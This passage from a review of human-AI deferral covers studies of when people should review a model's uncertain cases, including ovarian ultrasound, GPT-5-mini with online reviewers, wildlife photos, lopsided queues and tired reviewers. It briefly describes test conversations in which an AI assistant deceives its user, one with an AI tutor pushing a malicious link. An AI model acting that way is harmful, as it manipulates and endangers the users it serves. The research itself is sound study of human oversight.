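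Suppose the clinic uses Model B, and the specialist's label replaces the model's on every scan she reads. She mislabels 25% of the 200 doubtful scans and 3% of the other 800. Reading only the doubtful scans reduces the errors among them from 80 to 50. With the 20 errors among the unreviewed scans, 70 remain. If she read all 1,000 scans, 74 would remain, because she is slightly less accurate than the model on the other 800.

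### Doctors and ovarian ultrasound

Konuk, Welch and colleagues found this pattern in ultrasound images of ovarian tumours, in *A framework for assessing joint human-AI systems based on uncertainty estimation* (presented at MICCAI 2024, a medical imaging conference). Their data cover 3,652 patients from 20 centres in eight countries, and tissue analysis provided the correct diagnoses. Sixty-six doctors assessed the examinations, about 14 for each one, and 33 of the doctors were experts with over five years' experience.

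The doctors' error rate rose as the model's certainty fell, but the model's own error rate rose faster. Below a certain level of certainty the doctors were more accurate than the model, and above it they were less accurate. To find the best division of work, Konuk and colleagues add up the errors of both:

$$\mathrm{JRC}(\tau) = R_m(\tau) + R_h(\tau)$$

Here τ is the automated share, R_m is the model's errors on the cases it labels, and R_h is the doctors' errors on the rest, both as fractions of all cases. In the clinic example, this joint risk is 10% when the model labels everything, 7% when it labels 80% of the scans, and 7.4% when the specialist reads them all. An ordinary risk-coverage curve ignores the doctors' errors, so full review appears best.

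For every type of model tested, some division of the cases between doctors and the model did better than either alone. On images from unfamiliar ultrasound machines, their joint F1 was about 4% higher than either's alone, and doctors read only a quarter of the cases. Sending doctors more than the best share of cases made the results worse. That share depended heavily on the method. On familiar data, the joint F1 peaked with 5% of cases referred for one method and 40% for another.

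A hospital should expect a smaller gain than this. Konuk and colleagues reported each model with whichever certainty measure gave the lowest joint risk, and their main comparison uses whichever share of automated cases worked best. A hospital would have to choose that share in advance. They warn that a threshold chosen on validation data may not suit new hospitals or machines. The study also reused existing assessments, so no doctor worked through a queue of only uncertain cases.

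### People and GPT-5-mini

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected new human answers to 1,886 questions from nine sources. The questions covered expert knowledge, facts that need a web search, long texts, logic puzzles and conversations in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. Three to five people also answered each question without the model's suggestions, from a group of more than 420 recruited online.

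The team dropped one set of questions because the model got 98.3% of them right. They used 40% of the rest to calibrate confidence and choose thresholds, and tested on the remaining 952 questions. The model was right on 68.9% of these, and the majority answer from people was right on 49.9%. The best rule for choosing between the two was right on 69.3%, or about four more questions than the model alone. The study was far too small to distinguish a gain of that size from chance.

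People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. The same figures imply that the majority of people were right on about 60% of the questions the model got right, but on only 29% of those it got wrong. If people had reviewed all of the model's errors and nothing else, they would still have left about seven in ten uncorrected.

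Xu and colleagues also blame the model's confidence, which they say was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. This is clearest for the deception questions, where 39 ways of computing confidence all had an AUROC close to 0.5. In one of the three deception sets, the model was confidently wrong about 40% of the time. But across the 191 questions with the lowest confidence, the best measure had an AUROC of 0.81. Part of that result may only reflect differences in difficulty between the question sets, but it suggests that confidence could often identify likely errors, even though the people who received those questions usually couldn't correct them.

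### Showing reviewers two candidate answers

A review queue would send people the questions on which the model had low confidence. The team took the tenth of each set on which the model was least confident, or the fifth for the logic puzzles, and kept 122 of these questions for testing. The model answered 37.7% of them correctly. Unassisted people did no better, with 28.4% of individual answers and 35.2% of majority answers correct.

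A new group of 46 people then saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, before giving their own. For another 59 people, the model split each question into smaller ones, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to them. The table shows the share of individual answers that were right, separately for questions the model itself got right and those it got wrong.

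| Help given | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
| Two candidate answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |
| Smaller questions | 35.8% | 20.5% | 26.3% |

The two candidates raised accuracy by about ten percentage points, but two-thirds of that gain came from questions the model had answered correctly. On the questions it had got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points (95% interval −2.2 to 12.7). Accuracy by majority vote rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%, which is one question more than the model got right.

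Xu and colleagues call this overreliance. People adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. On the questions the model got wrong, people who adopted a suggestion were right 22.0% of the time, compared with 28.9% for those who rejected it. Some who adopted a suggestion were still right, presumably because one of the two candidates could be right even when the model's main answer was wrong. The suggestions did not make people less accurate overall on those questions, so the evidence for harm is weak. The results are better evidence that seeing the model's answers seldom helps people correct its errors.

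Splitting up the questions helped when the answer depended on several facts. It raised majority-vote accuracy on the web-search questions from 45% to 55%, while the model alone got 30%. Splitting failed on all 17 deception questions. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get its user to click a malicious link, and the model turned the task into ten questions about gardening. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

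All the participants were lay people, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that experts might do much better, especially on the graduate-level science questions. The participants could also consult other AI tools, so their answers were not fully independent of AI. The study tested only one model, and a different one might make errors that people find easier to correct.

### Telling reviewers that the model deferred

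Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested whether people do better when they know why they have received a case. Each of 198 online participants decided whether 80 photographs from automatic wildlife cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. A model had deferred all of the photographs, which were chosen so that it was right on exactly half. With each photograph, the screen showed the model's prediction, a statement that the model had deferred, both, or neither. The lower figures in the right-hand column were calculated from the averages in the paper.

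| | Prediction hidden | Prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% right | about 56% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people that the model had deferred a photograph raised their accuracy, but showing them its prediction lowered it. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew a photograph was difficult, but they did not measure how long people took. Their explanation for why predictions lowered accuracy has more support. Even without seeing its prediction, people tended to agree with the model when it was right, so showing them a correct prediction changed few answers and raised accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. People disagreed with the model more often when it was wrong, so showing them a wrong prediction could change more answers, and accuracy fell by 8.7 points. People were also more likely to follow the model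 when they were unsure.

This is consistent with the gain from the two candidate answers. Copying GPT-5-mini helped on average because it was more accurate than the individual participants on the low-confidence questions, whereas the wildlife model was less accurate than the participants on the chosen photographs, so copying it hurt. Such harm is a real danger when people review the cases a model is most likely to get wrong.

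The Serengeti study also shows why a replay can overstate the benefit of review. Individual volunteers had been right on 96.1% of the photographs used to design the system, but the participants were right on only about 60% of the deferred ones. The participants had less practice, which may explain part of the gap, but the deferred photographs were also much harder. When people did not see the model's prediction, they were right on 66.3% of the photographs it had labelled correctly and no better than guessing, at 50.5%, on the ones it had mislabelled.

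Telling reviewers that the model deferred a case may not help everywhere. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their exact results would carry over to other data or uses. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on the confidence of medical AI models, cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues. In that study, clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses and treatments than clinicians who had no model. An operator should therefore test the message on its own reviewers before relying on it.

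### Lopsided queues

A queue can also change how people judge the cases in it. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first tested which cases three deferral methods select. Collapsed lungs made up 3.2% of the chest X-rays used for training. When the methods deferred a tenth of all cases, they sent people between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs. If the test images had the same mix as the training images, about one in seven queued images would show a collapsed lung, so the queue would be more balanced than the original images. The queues were more extreme when the researchers removed most of one class from the training data. For photographs of galaxies, that class then made up about 90% of the queue under two of the three methods.

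In the second part of the study, 226 online participants each labelled 150 galaxies as "smooth" or "non-smooth", without feedback. One group saw equal numbers of both kinds, another saw nine smooth galaxies for every non-smooth one, and the third saw the reverse. Participants with an even mix labelled 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly, compared with 62% for those who saw mostly smooth ones. Those who saw mostly non-smooth galaxies did worse on the non-smooth ones.

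Pesenti and colleagues compare this to students who doubt a correct answer because they have just given the same answer several times in a row. In the lopsided groups, people who changed their answer after a long run were more often wrong. The reported averages suggest the same explanation. Participants whose galaxies were 90% smooth used the label "smooth" only about 57% of the time, and they were unusually accurate (86%) on the rare non-smooth galaxies. The lopsided mix therefore seems to have shifted their answers towards an even split without making them much worse at telling the two kinds apart.

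Earlier studies of airport and cancer screening found the opposite, that people tend to miss rare targets. Professional reviewers also learn what their queues usually contain, which these participants could not do without feedback. The experiment therefore shows that the mix of cases can affect accuracy, but a clinic would have to check which kind of case its own reviewers get wrong. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven.

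### Tired reviewers and confident ones

A reviewer can also become less accurate during the day. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, 2026) cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity was 82.74% in the early morning and 71.70% in the late morning. Those figures correspond to false-alarm rates of about 17% and 28% among cancer-free women. Mou and colleagues also found nine people in a public image-labelling dataset who had passed the attention checks but whose accuracy fell by more than ten percentage points between the first and second halves of a session.

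Differences between reviewers may be larger still, and a manager who looks only at how people work may not notice them. Sinha and Pandey scored the working style of the bookkeepers in the accounting study, separately for each client business. Bookkeepers scored higher if they decided fairly quickly and consistently and seldom revised their own decisions. A correction counted as surviving if no other reviewer later overturned it. In 1,211 of the 1,788 bookkeeper-business pairs with few self-revisions, the survival rate averaged 99.2%, and in the other 577 it averaged 5.2%. The second group had the higher working-style score (76.2 against 70.1).

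Sinha and Pandey defined the two groups by their survival rates, with a cut-off of 85%, so some gap was inevitable. Its size is still surprising, but another result suggests a less alarming explanation. Over 98% of all corrections survived, whether the bookkeeper was new to the business or had worked on it for months. The 577 pairings must then have made very few of the corrections, although they were 16% of the 3,579 pairings in the study. A single overturned correction could have given some of them a survival rate of zero. Sinha and Pandey may also have counted pairings with no corrections as zero, though the paper does not mention this.

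A correction's survival is only a proxy for its being right, since a wrong correction also survives if nobody checks it. Even so, the results are a good reason not to judge reviewers by speed and consistency. Survival rates also barely changed with time on the job, so experience didn't predict quality either. An operator can have a second person recheck a random sample of each reviewer's cases, including those where the reviewer agreed with the model.

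### Would specialists do better?

The weakest results in this section come from lay people, and trained specialists may correct more errors. The ultrasound study supports this, since doctors were more accurate than the model on its least certain cases. Results also varied less across models when an expert settled disagreements between the model and a less experienced doctor. The German breast-screening study described earlier is evidence that radiologists can correct errors in their daily work when an alert makes them look again, although those errors were their own, not the model's.

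But specialists' accuracy also depends on the case and the circumstances. The ultrasound doctors made more errors where the model was less certain, the radiologists' specificity fell within a morning, and the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues did worse after a model abstained. Specialists are a better choice for a difficult queue, but an operator still needs to measure their accuracy on those cases, because it will probably be lower than on ordinary ones.

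### Can routing learn where people succeed?

A system could also send people only the cases they are good at, which is the aim of learning to defer. Xu and colleagues found some promising patterns. In one deception set, people caught attempts to manipulate the user socially, such as steering a conversation towards someone's email address, while the model caught technical threats such as suspicious links. All 12 web-search questions that people got right and the model got wrong needed only one lookup. Xu and colleagues found these patterns after seeing the answers, so a router based on them would need testing on new questions.

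Cases where people are right and the model is wrong are scarce, which limits both the possible gain and the training data. If they made up 8.9% of the 634 questions used to set the thresholds, a router would have had about 56 examples to learn from, spread over eight very different sets. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) reports the same problem in a test that sent a small model's least confident answers to another model, Gemma 4 31B. The small model was right on 92.7% of 1,218 test prompts. Gemma was right on only 37 of the prompts the small model got wrong, so perfect routing would have reached 95.7%. Sending Gemma a tenth of the prompts raised accuracy to 93.4%, a gain of eight correct answers, while sending it half lowered accuracy to 87.7%.

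A router can also learn when a reviewer is likely to do well. Mou and colleagues trained one on how a person's accuracy changed during a session and on whether their recent answers had been right. They tested it by replaying the real answers of three annotators whose accuracy had drifted. It raised joint accuracy by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over a router that ignored time, though the last gain could be chance. They had built the training simulations from the same annotators' answers, so these results do not show that one session's pattern predicts the next. In their X-ray experiment, they simulated the radiologist and deliberately exaggerated the changes in accuracy.

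Most of the simulated gain came from the time pattern. Withholding all feedback on whether the person's recent answers were right reduced the gain by at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the person's accuracy departed from the usual pattern, but the system only gets feedback on cases it sends. If it stops sending cases to a tired reviewer, it gets no feedback to show when she has recovered, so Mou and colleagues suggest sending her an occasional case to check.
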